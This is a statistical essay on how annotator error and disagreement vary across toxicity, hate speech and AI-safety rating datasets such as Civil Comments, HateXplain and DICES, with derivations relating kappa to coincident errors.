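Knight and Leveson's programs do not pass this check. Matching the model to their error rate and variance gives an α of about 0.039 and a β of about 55. The model predicts about 2,130 inputs on which exactly two programs fail and 34 on which five or more fail. The actual numbers were 551 and 119. Two separate three-program voting systems built from the real programs both fail on an average of 0.75 inputs per million. The model's figure is 0.20, even though it exactly reproduces the rate at which two single programs fail together.

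The fitted beta curve falls steadily from its peak near zero, so it cannot represent a small cluster of inputs that are much harder than the rest. In harm labeling, comments with coded insults could form such a cluster. A beta-binomial fit would then overstate how independent two teams are.

### Working back from a published kappa

Many papers on datasets publish neither the individual labels nor the disagreement rate, only a measure of inter-rater reliability such as kappa. Kappa compares D with the disagreement expected if the same labels fell on items at random, which is 2P(1 − P), where P is the average harm share. Since Var(p) = P(1 − P) − D/2,

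κ = 1 − D/(2P(1 − P)) = Var(p) / (P(1 − P))

This assumes that annotators are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could have labeled any item. It is only approximate for versions of kappa that calculate chance agreement from each annotator's own share of "harmful" labels.

Wong and Paritosh (2022) use a closely related measure in *k-Rater Reliability*, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from differences between items. They cite a 1973 proof that it is equivalent to a version of kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight. With only two labels, all disagreements are the same size, so the intraclass correlation is equivalent to ordinary kappa. A standard formula predicts the reliability of averaged ratings for any number of annotators from as few as two ratings per item, but Wong and Paritosh know of no such formula for majority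 votes on binary labels.

Kappa is proportional to the variance of the harm share, so a high kappa does not imply a large spread of difficulty. Suppose half the items are harmful and every annotator labels every item correctly. The harm share is 1 for half the items and 0 for the rest, so Var(p) takes its largest possible value, 0.25, and kappa is 1. But no item has any difficulty, so Var(θ) is zero. If annotators instead label by coin toss, the harm share is 0.5 for every item and kappa is 0. Var(θ) is still zero, because every item is equally difficult.

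To get from kappa to coincident error, one needs P and e as well. Substituting D = 2P(1 − P)(1 − κ) into e − D/2 gives

P(both wrong) = e − P(1 − P)(1 − κ)

Var(θ) = e(1 − e) − P(1 − P)(1 − κ)

In a dataset with a kappa of 0.6 where annotators label 20% of items harmful on average, two annotators disagree on about 12.8% of items. If they have the same error rate, each is wrong alone on half of those, or 6.4% of all items. With an error rate of 10%, they are therefore both wrong on 10 − 6.4 = 3.6% of items, and with an error rate of 15%, on 8.6%. Papers commonly report kappa and often allow the average share of items labeled harmful to be calculated, but they seldom give an error rate against an outside reference.

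Kappas from different datasets are also hard to compare directly. With a D of 12%, kappa is 0.76 if half of all labels are "harmful", 0.63 if a fifth are, and 0.33 if a tenth are. If e is 10%, the coincident error rate is 4% in all three cases, so the lower kappas come entirely from the rarity of harmful labels.

A published kappa also applies only to the mix of items in its dataset, and researchers often collect more borderline comments than a filter would process in practice. With the individual labels, one can weight each item according to the usage distribution, Q, and recalculate the statistics, which isn't possible from kappa alone.

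### How many annotators per item?

Advice on how many labels to collect per item conflicts, largely because researchers want to estimate different things. For an average over items, such as the coincident error rate, adding items improves the estimate more than adding labels per item. If difficulty follows the beta distribution in the table above, 10,000 labels estimate the 4% rate with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points when spread over 5,000 items, and 0.40 points when spread over 1,000. Two or three labels per item is about the best use of that many labels, though more become worthwhile if each item also needs an expensive reference label.

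*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a similar result for human ratings that rank competing systems. Rankings were more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

More labels per item are needed if the aim is to find out which items are hard. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used a 2020 dataset of inference problems with 100 labels each. It measured how evenly the labels on each problem were divided, first with all 100 and then with random subsets. The measurements from three labels correlated at only 0.44 with those from all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten labels and 0.85 for twenty.

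Kohli also trained language models to predict how people's labels would divide. Training on three labels per problem gave 81% of the improvement that 100 labels gave in matching the overall proportions, but only 51% of the improvement in identifying the divisive problems. In an exploratory test on safety labels from the 2023 DICES dataset, the corresponding figures were 90% and 62%. On the inference problems, models needed 20 to 50 labels per item before their ranking of divisive problems stopped improving much. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how far ratings split into opposing camps, also finds little gain in precision beyond 20 annotators per item. Some variability remained in its datasets however many annotators there were.

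Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten labels per item are too few to reliably compare two AI models against human labels on many common measures. They also found that a fixed budget is sometimes better spent on collecting 100 labels for each of a few items. Their results come from simulated annotators, and they had to assume how graded answers to a single item are distributed because none of their datasets had enough answers per item to show it.

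Pandita and colleagues avoided that assumption by resampling real labels. They simulated one model that answers like the annotators and another with 30% of its answers randomly altered, then looked for the smallest set of labels needed to tell the two apart. For 350 DICES conversations, the smallest sets had 40 or 100 labels per conversation. For a 2021 collection of social media comments rated for toxicity, one label per comment was enough when the measure depended only on the most common label, while measures that compare the full range of answers needed 4 to 40.

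The toxicity comments came in batches of 20, with the same people labeling every comment in a batch. Pandita and colleagues found that 500 labels were enough to detect the difference in accuracy when they ignored the batching, but that 2,500 were needed when they kept the batches together. An unusually lenient annotator affects every item in a batch, so twenty labels from one person give less information about the annotator pool than twenty labels from twenty people.

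Estimates of difficulty have the same problem, because labeling more items with the same small group makes them more precise for that group but not for the pool that a second team would come from. With a million test inputs, Lee and Eckhardt could estimate the average failure rate of the 27 programs to within about 1%, but they stress that this precision does not extend to the wider population of programmers. A developer who wants to predict how new annotators will label therefore needs many different people, even if each item gets only two or three labels.

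### Predicting disagreement from the text

Developers could use extra labels more efficiently if they could predict which items annotators will disagree on. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict the variance of an item's ratings from its text alone. They used three datasets in which annotators had rated comments for offensiveness (2020), hate speech (2020) and toxicity (2021) on three- or five-point scales. The correlation between predicted and observed variance was about 0.3 for toxicity, 0.4 for offensiveness and 0.45 for hate speech.

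These modest correlations probably understate how well the text predicts disagreement. The offensiveness and toxicity items had only four or five ratings each, so their observed variances are noisy, and even a perfect forecast of the true variance would match them poorly. The hate speech dataset had the highest correlation and the most ratings, about 11 per item, which fits this explanation, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

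The models did worst on the most divided items. Zhang and Çöltekin score opposition from 0 to 1, where 1 means that half the annotators chose the low end of the scale and half the high end. For items with observed scores near 1, the models predicted about 0.4. This is partly because such items were rare in the training data and partly because a small number of ratings can exaggerate a split. If 80% of the pool would call a comment harmless, five annotators will split three to two, in either direction, about 26% of the time. Zhang and Çöltekin add that some opposition comes from the annotators' politics and experience, and the text given to a model doesn't include that information.

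They suggest assigning more annotators to items that are likely to be contentious. The pair formula remains unbiased under this policy because the number of labels depends on the text and is fixed before anyone answers. The developer must still average over items, giving each the weight it has in use, because pooling all pairs of labels would give the contentious items too much influence.

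## How much does difficulty vary in toxicity and hate speech data?

Several public datasets of toxic comments and hate speech have between three and ten labels per item. The main ones date from 2016 to 2021, and researchers were still reanalyzing them in 2026. In the dataset with the most detailed published counts, all five annotators agreed on 42% of tweets and split three to two on 28%. Its creators deliberately looked for contentious tweets, so the share split three to two would probably be nearer 10 or 15% in an ordinary stream of tweets. A minority of items therefore accounts for most of the disagreement, but the size of that minority depends heavily on how researchers choose the items and how many answers they offer annotators.

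### Wikipedia and news comments

Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, helped create two of the largest collections. The first, described in *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), has at least ten labels for each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Annotators judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of annotators called only 0.9% attacks, too few to train a classifier. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. The majority called 16.9% of these attacks, so nearly all the attacks in the dataset come from the second group.

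Wulczyn and colleagues report an inter-rater reliability of 0.45, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. If individual annotators answered "attack" about as often as the majority did (11.7% of the time), two annotators would disagree on about 11% of comments. The paper also notes that most comments did not get a unanimous label. With ten labels per comment, this is weak evidence of widespread difficulty, because occasional random errors would also prevent unanimity. Suppose all comments were equally hard and each annotator mislabeled a random 7% of them. Ten annotators would fail to agree unanimously on 52% of comments, while three annotators would do so on only 20%. Shares of unanimous items are therefore comparable only between datasets with the same number of labels per item.

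A set of 8,000 comments with 20 labels each suggests that most comments have a clear majority. Wulczyn and colleagues used the labels of some annotators to predict the majority verdict of ten others. Given one comment that the ten called an attack and one that they did not, a single annotator ranked the two correctly 88.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and the average of a group of ten did so 98.5% of the time. Most individual errors therefore cancel out in a larger group, although both groups came from the same pool and would share any mistake common to it.

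The second Jigsaw collection, Civil Comments, contains 1.8 million comments from news sites. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, gave annotators four options: "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Overall, 8.0% of comments were toxic, but the figure was 28.4% for comments that mentioned homosexuality. A filter on a site that often covers gay rights would therefore process a very different mix of comments from a filter on a general news site.

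Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reanalyzed 1.25 million of these comments, 66% of which have four raters. A comment counts as toxic there if at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic, so a "hard to say" rating has the same effect as "not toxic", and raters' doubt can look like agreement that a comment is harmless. To estimate how often individuals err, they compared one rater with the majority of the others. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, a single rater wrongly flagged 6% of those with no "you" or similar form of address, and 10% of those with four or more such words.

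The language model Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% and 51% of the comments in the same two groups. So difficulty varies far more for this model than for people, at least on this one dimension. The other six language models that Yue and Vance tested also flagged too many comments that address someone, so a second model would be a poor check on such comments.

### What five labels show about the spread

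*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) reports how many tweets received each possible split of annotators' votes. The researchers collected 10,753 English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, and five Americans labeled each one offensive or not offensive. To reduce careless answers, the researchers inserted test tweets on which three expert linguists had agreed and discarded the work of annotators who did badly on them.

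All five annotators agreed on 4,535 tweets, four agreed on 3,156, and 3,062 split three to two. Leonardelli and colleagues do not calculate an error rate or a variance, but their counts give an average minority share, min(p, 1 − p), of 17.3%, with a variance of 0.028 across tweets. If the majority label is used as the reference, this average is a lower bound on the error rate.

The variance needs a correction for the small number of labels per tweet before it can serve as a lower bound. If every tweet split the annotator pool 17.5% to 82.5%, chance alone would give a variance of 0.022, with unanimous verdicts on 38% of tweets, four-to-one splits on 41% and three-to-two splits on 21%. The actual shares are 42%, 29% and 28%. Unanimous verdicts and three-to-two splits are both more common than chance would produce, so difficulty does vary, but by less than the raw variance.

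Five labels per tweet are enough to estimate without bias the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.144 here, and the average of [p(1 − p)]², which is 0.0285. Many distributions of the harm share fit both numbers. In the one with the lowest error rate, annotators agree on 27% of tweets and split 73 to 27 on each of the others. Its error rate is 19.8% and its Var(θ) is 0.0145. Every other distribution that fits has at least as large a variance, whichever reference labels one chooses. Two annotators therefore both mislabel at least 5.4% of these tweets, compared with 3.9% if errors were independent and occurred at the minimum rate of 19.8%. The true difference could be much larger, because tweets that nearly everyone mislabels look unanimous.

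### Separating the comment from the annotator

A three-to-two split can arise because a comment is borderline or because two unusually strict people happened to label it. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these two influences in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. Their Measuring Hate Speech corpus has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labeled in 2019 by 11,143 annotators. They planned to have four annotators label each comment. Each annotator labeled 20 ordinary comments plus six from a shared reference set, which let the researchers compare annotators who had otherwise seen different comments.

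Instead of asking only whether a comment was hate speech, Kennedy and colleagues asked ten graded questions about components of it, such as insult, violence and genocide. They combined the answers with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. For comment n, question i and annotator j, the model is

log(P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)) = sₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

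Here sₙ is how hateful the comment is, and δᵢ is how extreme the question is. The term αⱼ measures how much hatefulness it takes to make this annotator choose a higher answer, and τₖ is the size of the step from one answer to the next. (Kennedy and colleagues write θ for the first term, which is not the same as difficulty.)

With a single yes-or-no question, the probability that an annotator says "yes" depends only on how far the comment lies above or below their threshold. It is 50% at the threshold, 73% one unit above it and 95% three units above it. A call for genocide and a message of support are both easy to label because they lie far from nearly everyone's threshold, on opposite sides. If the majority provides the reference label, the hard comments are those near the typical threshold, and how much difficulty varies depends on how many comments lie near it.

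The model's reliability was 94% for comments, so only about 6% of the variance in their scores came from measurement error. Kennedy and colleagues consider this enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. Annotators can still disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, because a comment can be measured very precisely as borderline. Reliability was also 94% for annotators, so some people are consistently stricter than others. Kennedy and colleagues therefore expect strict and lenient annotators to give different answers to the same comment, and do not treat this as a defect in the data.

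The corpus is less useful for counting how often raters disagree. Zhang and Çöltekin kept only items with at least four ratings on its hate speech question, which left 5,990. The number is probably this low partly because Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose labels seemed poor.

### More answers, more disagreement

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected ratings of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. Almost all of these must have been rated "not at all toxic", because 53% of comments had that median rating and 28% of those were unanimous, which is about 15% of all comments.

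Most of the disagreement was mild. On a scale numbered from 0 to 4, the variance of a comment's five ratings can be at most 4.8, when two people choose one end of the scale and three choose the other. The median variance was 0.8. Only 7.5% of comments had a variance of 3.0 or more, which Kumar and colleagues describe as widespread disagreement, and 0.03% reached the maximum.

To build a filter that gives yes-or-no labels, a developer has to choose a point on the scale where "toxic" begins. Kumar and colleagues count "moderately toxic" and above as toxic. In one of their examples, a tweet calls someone a weirdo for making memes all day. Two raters found it very toxic, one moderately, one slightly and one not at all. With the cut at "moderately toxic", the tweet is labeled toxic by three votes to two. With the cut at "slightly toxic", the vote is four to one for toxic, and at "very toxic" it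 is three to two for not toxic. A cut hides disagreement between ratings on the same side of it, so the 85% of comments without identical ratings would include many with a unanimous yes-or-no verdict. Raters remain divided on comments near the cut, and moving the cut changes which comments those are.

HateXplain, a 2021 dataset of 20,148 posts, has three labels per post and three classes: hate speech, offensive and normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. They also disagreed on 950 test posts, but 405 of these disagreements were only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive. Merging these two classes into "harmful" leaves 545 disputed posts, about 29% of the test set. (The paper's class totals add up to 1,924 test posts, but it lists the size of the test set as 1,892.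 The difference hardly affects the result.) The average minority share is then about 9.5%, again a lower bound on the error rate, and the disagreement rate between pairs of annotators is about 19%.

Three labels per item are too few to separate nearly unanimous items from closely split ones. When the annotator pool splits 90/10 on an item, three annotators drawn at random disagree 27% of the time, and when it splits 60/40, they are unanimous 28% of the time.

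The table gives the figures for all six datasets. The minority shares and the merged HateXplain row are calculated from published counts. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Dataset | Items | Labels per item | Harmful by majority | Unanimous | One dissenter | Closer split | Average minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks, 2016 (Wulczyn and colleagues) | 115,737 | 10 | 11.7% | under half | – | – | – |
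| Civil Comments, 2019 (Borkan and colleagues) | 1,804,875 | mostly 4 | 8.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Measuring Hate Speech, 2020 (Kennedy and colleagues) | 50,070 | 4 planned | – | – | – | – | – |
| Political tweets, 2021 (Leonardelli and colleagues) | 10,753 | 5 | 31% | 42% | 29% | 28% | at least 17.3% |
| Toxicity on a five-point scale, 2021 (Kumar and colleagues) | 107,620 | 5 | – | 15% | – | – | – |
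| HateXplain training set, 2021, three classes (Muhumuza and colleagues) | 15,383 | 3 | – | 51.3% | 48.7% split | – | – |
| HateXplain test set, two classes | about 1,900 | 3 | 59% | 71% | 29% | not possible | at least 9.5% |

### Where the hard items are

In HateXplain, annotators disagreed on 67.9% of the posts whose majority label was "offensive", compared with 50.5% for "hate speech" and 35.5% for "normal". This is partly because "offensive" is the middle class, so its posts can border on either of the other two. These percentages don't show whether the annotators misread the posts or set different thresholds for hate.

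Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets on which annotators split three to two and found several recurring types. Many lacked context, such as a tweet about throwing "this clowns bike" off a bridge, which doesn't show who the clown is or whether the writer is joking. Others expressed anger at nobody in particular, such as "Enough of this crap!" Rhetorical questions were very common. In one tweet, the writer asked whether a police officer would have treated George Floyd the same way if Floyd had been white, which could be an accusation or a sincere question.

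Zhang and Çöltekin give examples from a 2020 dataset of offensive language. Six annotators split evenly on a sarcastic tweet about Donald Trump enjoying April Fools' Day as the one day when fake news is acceptable. Five annotators split three to two on a comment that criticizes men for calling their girlfriends "bitches", because some objected to the word and others considered the author's intent. Another three-to-two split was over a remark about mortality that opens with a form of a racial slur, apparently used to address the reader casually. Reclaimed slurs are similarly hard to label because the same word can be an insult or a sign of familiarity, depending on who uses it.

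Annotators from outside a community may be more likely to misjudge such language. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a text targets with ratings from outsiders. They disagreed most about content targeting Black and LGBTQ+ people, and outsiders rated it more toxic in both cases. Outsiders may be mistaking reclaimed slurs for attacks, though the ratings alone are not enough to confirm this.

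The raters of Civil Comments saw each comment without the one it replied to, which must have made some replies hard to judge. But showing the conversation doesn't remove all the difficulty. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label nearly 3,000 Reddit comments while viewing the preceding discussion. The researchers were interested in implicit toxicity, where a commenter says something harmful without using a toxic word, or says one thing and implies another. Many apparent disagreements turned out to be different but defensible readings of what the commenter had implied.

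Automatic classifiers struggle with the same items as people. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) reports that classifiers of the political tweets reach an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of about 0.91 on unanimous tweets but only 0.62 on three-to-two splits. Several newer models show the same trend. In HateXplain, accuracy falls from about 80% on undisputed posts to 58% or less on disputed ones. Classifiers may be slightly better than these scores suggest, because the reference label of a closely split item is unreliable. Another five annotators could easily have voted three to two the other way.

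### What oversampling does to the answer

Random sampling would have produced mostly harmless text, so all the research teams that chose their own items had good reason not to rely on it. Kumar and colleagues ran a pilot with 800 comments, spread evenly over the range of toxicity scores from Jigsaw's automatic tool, Perspective. Agreement was 90% in the lowest tenth of the range and 65% in two of the tenths above the midpoint. The team then took 20% of the final dataset from one of those two tenths and 5% from the lowest. Weighted by the final mix, the pilot figures give an average agreement of 72%. On a platform where nearly all comments have low scores, average agreement would be much closer to 90%.

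The effect is easier to calculate for the political tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues ran five classifiers on 400,000 tweets, and the classifiers agreed unanimously on about 92% of them. For labeling, however, the researchers selected equal numbers of tweets with five-to-zero, four-to-one and three-to-two votes. They also balanced tweets classified as offensive with tweets classified as not offensive.

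Annotators found some of these groups much easier to label than others. All five agreed on 75% of the tweets that every classifier had called non-offensive, and they split three to two on only 8%. Of the tweets that every classifier had called offensive, about a third got a unanimous verdict, a third split four to one, and a third split three to two.

One can use these figures to estimate how often the annotators would have agreed on the full 400,000 tweets. The estimate depends on how many of the 92% were predicted to be offensive, which the published percentages don't show. If none were, annotators would all agree on about 72% of all tweets and split three to two on 10%. If a quarter were, the figures would be 62% and 16%. Both estimates are for tweets with political hashtags, which are probably more divisive than everyday messages.

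Kennedy and colleagues planned for this kind of correction. They oversampled comments predicted to be very hateful and comments likely to support a group, but gave every comment in their collection some chance of selection. Users can therefore reweight the labeled comments to match the original mix, or the mix that a particular filter receives.

Weighting the tweets back lowers the error rate and the variance of difficulty, but it makes shared errors more frequent relative to chance. In the weighted data, where 72% of tweets are unanimous, the same method gives a minimum error rate of 8.1% and a minimum Var(θ) of 0.009, down from 19.8% and 0.0145. Two annotators would both be wrong on at least 1.5% of tweets, compared with 0.7% if their errors were independent and occurred at the minimum rate. Mistakes therefore coincide about 2.3 times as often as they would by chance, up from 1.4 times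 in the oversampled data. An annotator who errs on 8.1% of all tweets would err on at least 19% of those that another annotator got wrong.

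## How much does difficulty vary in safety ratings of AI conversations?

Datasets for AI safety research have far fewer items than the comment collections but 20 to 104 labels per item. In one of them, DICES-350, an expert also rated every conversation. Two of its annotators would disagree on roughly four conversations in ten, compared with about three in ten for the political tweets of 2021. The majority disagreed with the expert on 34% of the conversations, mostly by rating conversations safe when the expert considered them unsafe.

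### From sixteen answers to one verdict

The Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety (DICES) dataset takes its conversations from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot, into an undesirable or unsafe reply (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). Each conversation has at most five turns. Annotators read the whole conversation but judged only the chatbot's last reply.

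The dataset has two parts. For DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. For DICES-990, 173 people in India and the United States each rated some of the 990 conversations, giving each conversation 60 to 70 ratings. The researchers collected DICES-990 in two rounds (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*). The first round had an uneven mix of Indian and American annotators, so they had a mostly new group, with equal numbers from each country, rate the same conversations. Only DICES-350 has an expert's safety verdict for every conversation, so it is the only part where one can estimate difficulty against an outside reference.

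Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. According to Homan and colleagues, the researchers also checked people who disagreed with others unusually often. This filtering partly favored agreement, so the full pool of annotators would probably have disagreed somewhat more.

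Annotators answered 16 questions about each reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting a brand. They could answer "yes" (unsafe), "no" (safe) or "unsure". A single "yes" made the annotator's overall verdict on the conversation "unsafe". If there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the verdict was "unsure". It was "safe" only if every answer was "no".

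This rule biases ratings toward "unsafe". An annotator who answers "yes" by mistake to 1% of the questions would mark about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe, if the mistakes were independent. The rule also hides some disagreement. Someone who objects to a political remark and someone who objects to a medical claim reach the same overall verdict, though neither accepts the other's reason.

Of the 36,400 verdicts, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The Eckhardt–Lee model has only right and wrong answers, so "unsure" verdicts have to be counted as one of the other two or left out. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait for their return. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. The harm share is 59% if "unsure" counts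 as not unsafe, 64% without the unsure annotators, and 66% if "unsure" counts as unsafe.

The best way to count "unsure" verdicts depends on how a developer uses the labels. A filter that blocks only replies that annotators called unsafe lets doubtful ones through, so the estimates below count "unsure" as not unsafe. Because there are so few unsure verdicts, this choice matters mainly for conversations on which annotators are almost evenly divided.

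### How widely the harm share varies

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement among the 104 annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.187 among men, 0.160 among women, and 0.175 between men and women. Weighting these figures by the number of annotator pairs gives about 0.17 for the whole pool.

Alpha is this low even though an average of about 70% of annotators in each age group gave the most common answer. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, and two people would often agree by chance here because "safe" is the most common verdict. With the three possible verdicts, an alpha of 0.17 corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 43%. With "unsure" counted as not unsafe, the rate is about 37%.

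The same figures give the variance of the harm share, which is the reliability multiplied by P(1 − P), or 0.17 × 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.038. The harm share averages 33%, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, so a sizable minority of annotators must disagree with the majority on many conversations.

A beta distribution with this average and spread would put the harm share between 30% and 70% for about 46% of conversations, below 10% for one in eight, and above 90% for hardly any. More than half the pool would answer "unsafe" on a fifth of conversations. These estimates depend on the assumed distribution, but Aroyo and colleagues have released every annotator's answers, so anyone can replace them with exact counts.

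### The expert against the crowd

The expert verdicts in DICES-350 come from Google's own trust and safety staff, who write annotation guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. One expert rated each conversation and gave a reason, and a pool of five experts then verified the rating. Aroyo and colleagues compared these verdicts with the majority of the annotators:

| | Share of conversations | Number of conversations |
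|---|---|---|
| Expert says unsafe, majority says safe | 30% | about 105 |
| Expert says safe, majority says unsafe | 4% | about 14 |
| Expert and majority agree | 66% | about 231 |

If the expert is right, difficulty is above one half on about a third of the conversations, and nearly nine in ten of the majority's errors would be cases of missed harm.

The comparison also limits how accurate individual annotators can be. Each annotator errs at least half the time on the disputed third. Given a disagreement rate of 37%, the average error rate over all conversations must be at least 29%, and the variance of difficulty at least 0.02. Two annotators would both be wrong on at least 11% of conversations, compared with 8% if they erred independently at a rate of 29%. The true figures would be higher if, for example, large majorities contradicted the expert on some of the disputed conversations.

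### Did the annotators miss harm, or apply another standard?

The annotators flagged far fewer conversations than the expert did. The rule for combining answers cannot explain this gap, because it turns any single "yes" into an "unsafe" verdict and so should have made the annotators look stricter than they were.

A more serious possibility is that the annotators and the expert applied different standards. For harmful content, annotators judged whether a conversation "could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm". They could answer "no" for a reply that is merely offensive or careless, but an expert applying a company's safety policy might still reject it. Other questions covered milder problems, but the full set may not have matched the policy, so an annotator could answer all 16 questions correctly and still contradict the expert.

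If annotators and experts differed only in how much harm they tolerate, the share of annotators who rated each conversation harmful would still rank the conversations correctly, and a developer could set the threshold below 50%. Under the beta distribution above, a threshold of about 30% would label roughly half the conversations unsafe, close to the expert's share. But a majority that was only more tolerant than the expert would not flag any conversation the expert considered safe, and here it flagged 14. If the majority flagged 20–24% of all conversations, those 14 are about one in five or six of the ones it flagged. Tolerance can account for much of the gap, but annotators and experts also judged some conversations differently for other reasons.

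The expert may be wrong about some of these. Verification by five colleagues is a safeguard, but they checked an existing verdict and its reasons, so their answers were not independent. They also work under the same policy, so they may overlook the same things. The 34% is a rate of conflict with one company's experts, and is an error rate only if one adopts their policy as the standard.

The sample may also make missed harm look more common, relative to false alarms, than it is in ordinary use. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for an even split of conversations previously labeled safe and unsafe. If the expert called half of them unsafe, the majority missed about 60% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 8% of the safe ones. At those rates, on a service where 2% of conversations are unsafe, the majority would miss harm in 1.2% of all conversations and raise a false alarm in 7.8%. Missed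 harm would be more common than false alarms only if more than about 12% of conversations were unsafe.

The 8% is probably too high for ordinary conversations, because even the safe conversations behind it involved people trying to provoke the chatbot. A request for a recipe is much easier to recognize as harmless. The 8% example still shows that whether most shared errors are false alarms or missed threats depends on the mix of conversations as well as on the annotators. It doesn't account for severity, and a developer may consider one missed threat worse than many false alarms.

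LaMDA's replies are also several years old. DICES contains no long AI agent tasks or expert-level technical advice, which annotators could find difficult for other reasons. Applying the 34% figure to the output of 2026 systems would require a new comparison.

### Agreement between groups of annotators

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared groups of DICES-350 annotators by measuring agreement within each group, agreement between its members and everyone else, and agreement between its most common answer and everyone else's. The second measure is Wong and colleagues' cross-kappa, and all three correct for chance.

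| Group | Annotators | Members with each other | Members with everyone else | Majority with everyone else's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 0.800 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.800 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 0.796 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 0.747 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.740 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.552 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 0.446 |
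| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.543 |

Any two raters agree little, but a man and a woman agree about as much as two men or two women do. Dividing the agreement between men and women (0.175) by the geometric mean of the reliability within each group gives 1.01, so the two groups find largely the same conversations unsafe. One group could still be somewhat stricter throughout.

The majority votes of men and women agree much more closely than individual raters do. If men and women each label a fifth to a quarter of conversations unsafe by majority vote, an agreement score of 0.8 means they differ on only 6–7% of conversations. The combined majority vote differs from the expert's label on 34%. The two groups must therefore disagree with the expert on mostly the same conversations, as expected when two teams share a difficulty function.

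In the last column, the majority answer among White annotators agrees much less with everyone else's than the majority answers of Black, Latine or Asian annotators do, although these groups are about the same size. This is partly because White men answered "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for the whole pool. White men were also the only group whose members agreed with each other significantly more than with outsiders after correction for multiple comparisons. But the pool included only nine White men, so this is weak evidence about White American men in general.

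The lynching-tree conversation shows how such a difference can change a label. Of the 25 White annotators, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators. A team drawn only from the White annotators would usually not have labeled it unsafe. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans makes Black annotators more sensitive to the reference. Knowledge may also matter, because an annotator who does not recognize the reference has little reason to object to the chatbot's reply.

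In a statistical model of both parts of DICES, Homan and colleagues found that the severity of a conversation's harm affected ratings in every racial and ethnic group. Indigenous and South Asian annotators were especially sensitive to it, though only ten annotators were Indigenous. Several other differences appeared only for combinations of race and gender. Agreement also differed between Asian men (0.193) and Asian women (0.073), which the figure for Asian annotators as a whole doesn't show.

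Which rater characteristics matter depends on the material. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analyzed a 2023 dataset of 4,554 social media comments, which more than 4,300 people from 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. Raters' age and region of the world both made a significant difference in that dataset, whereas age made no significant difference in DICES-350. Agreement within regions was between 0.087 and 0.143. A developer who recruits a second team from another group therefore cannot assume that the group will rate every kind of harm differently.

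### Images chosen for disagreement

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to images with a dataset called DIVE, which contains 1,000 text prompts, each paired with an image that an AI system generated from it. The researchers recruited 637 annotators from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and annotators from between 20 and 30 of the groups rated each pair. Each annotator rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale for how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it.

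The overall reliability was 0.24, somewhat higher than in DICES-350. The difference means little, because the answer scales differ and Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose pairs likely to divide people. Some group differences resembled those in DICES. Black annotators aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else, and groups defined by ethnicity and either age or gender were often more cohesive than the broader groups.

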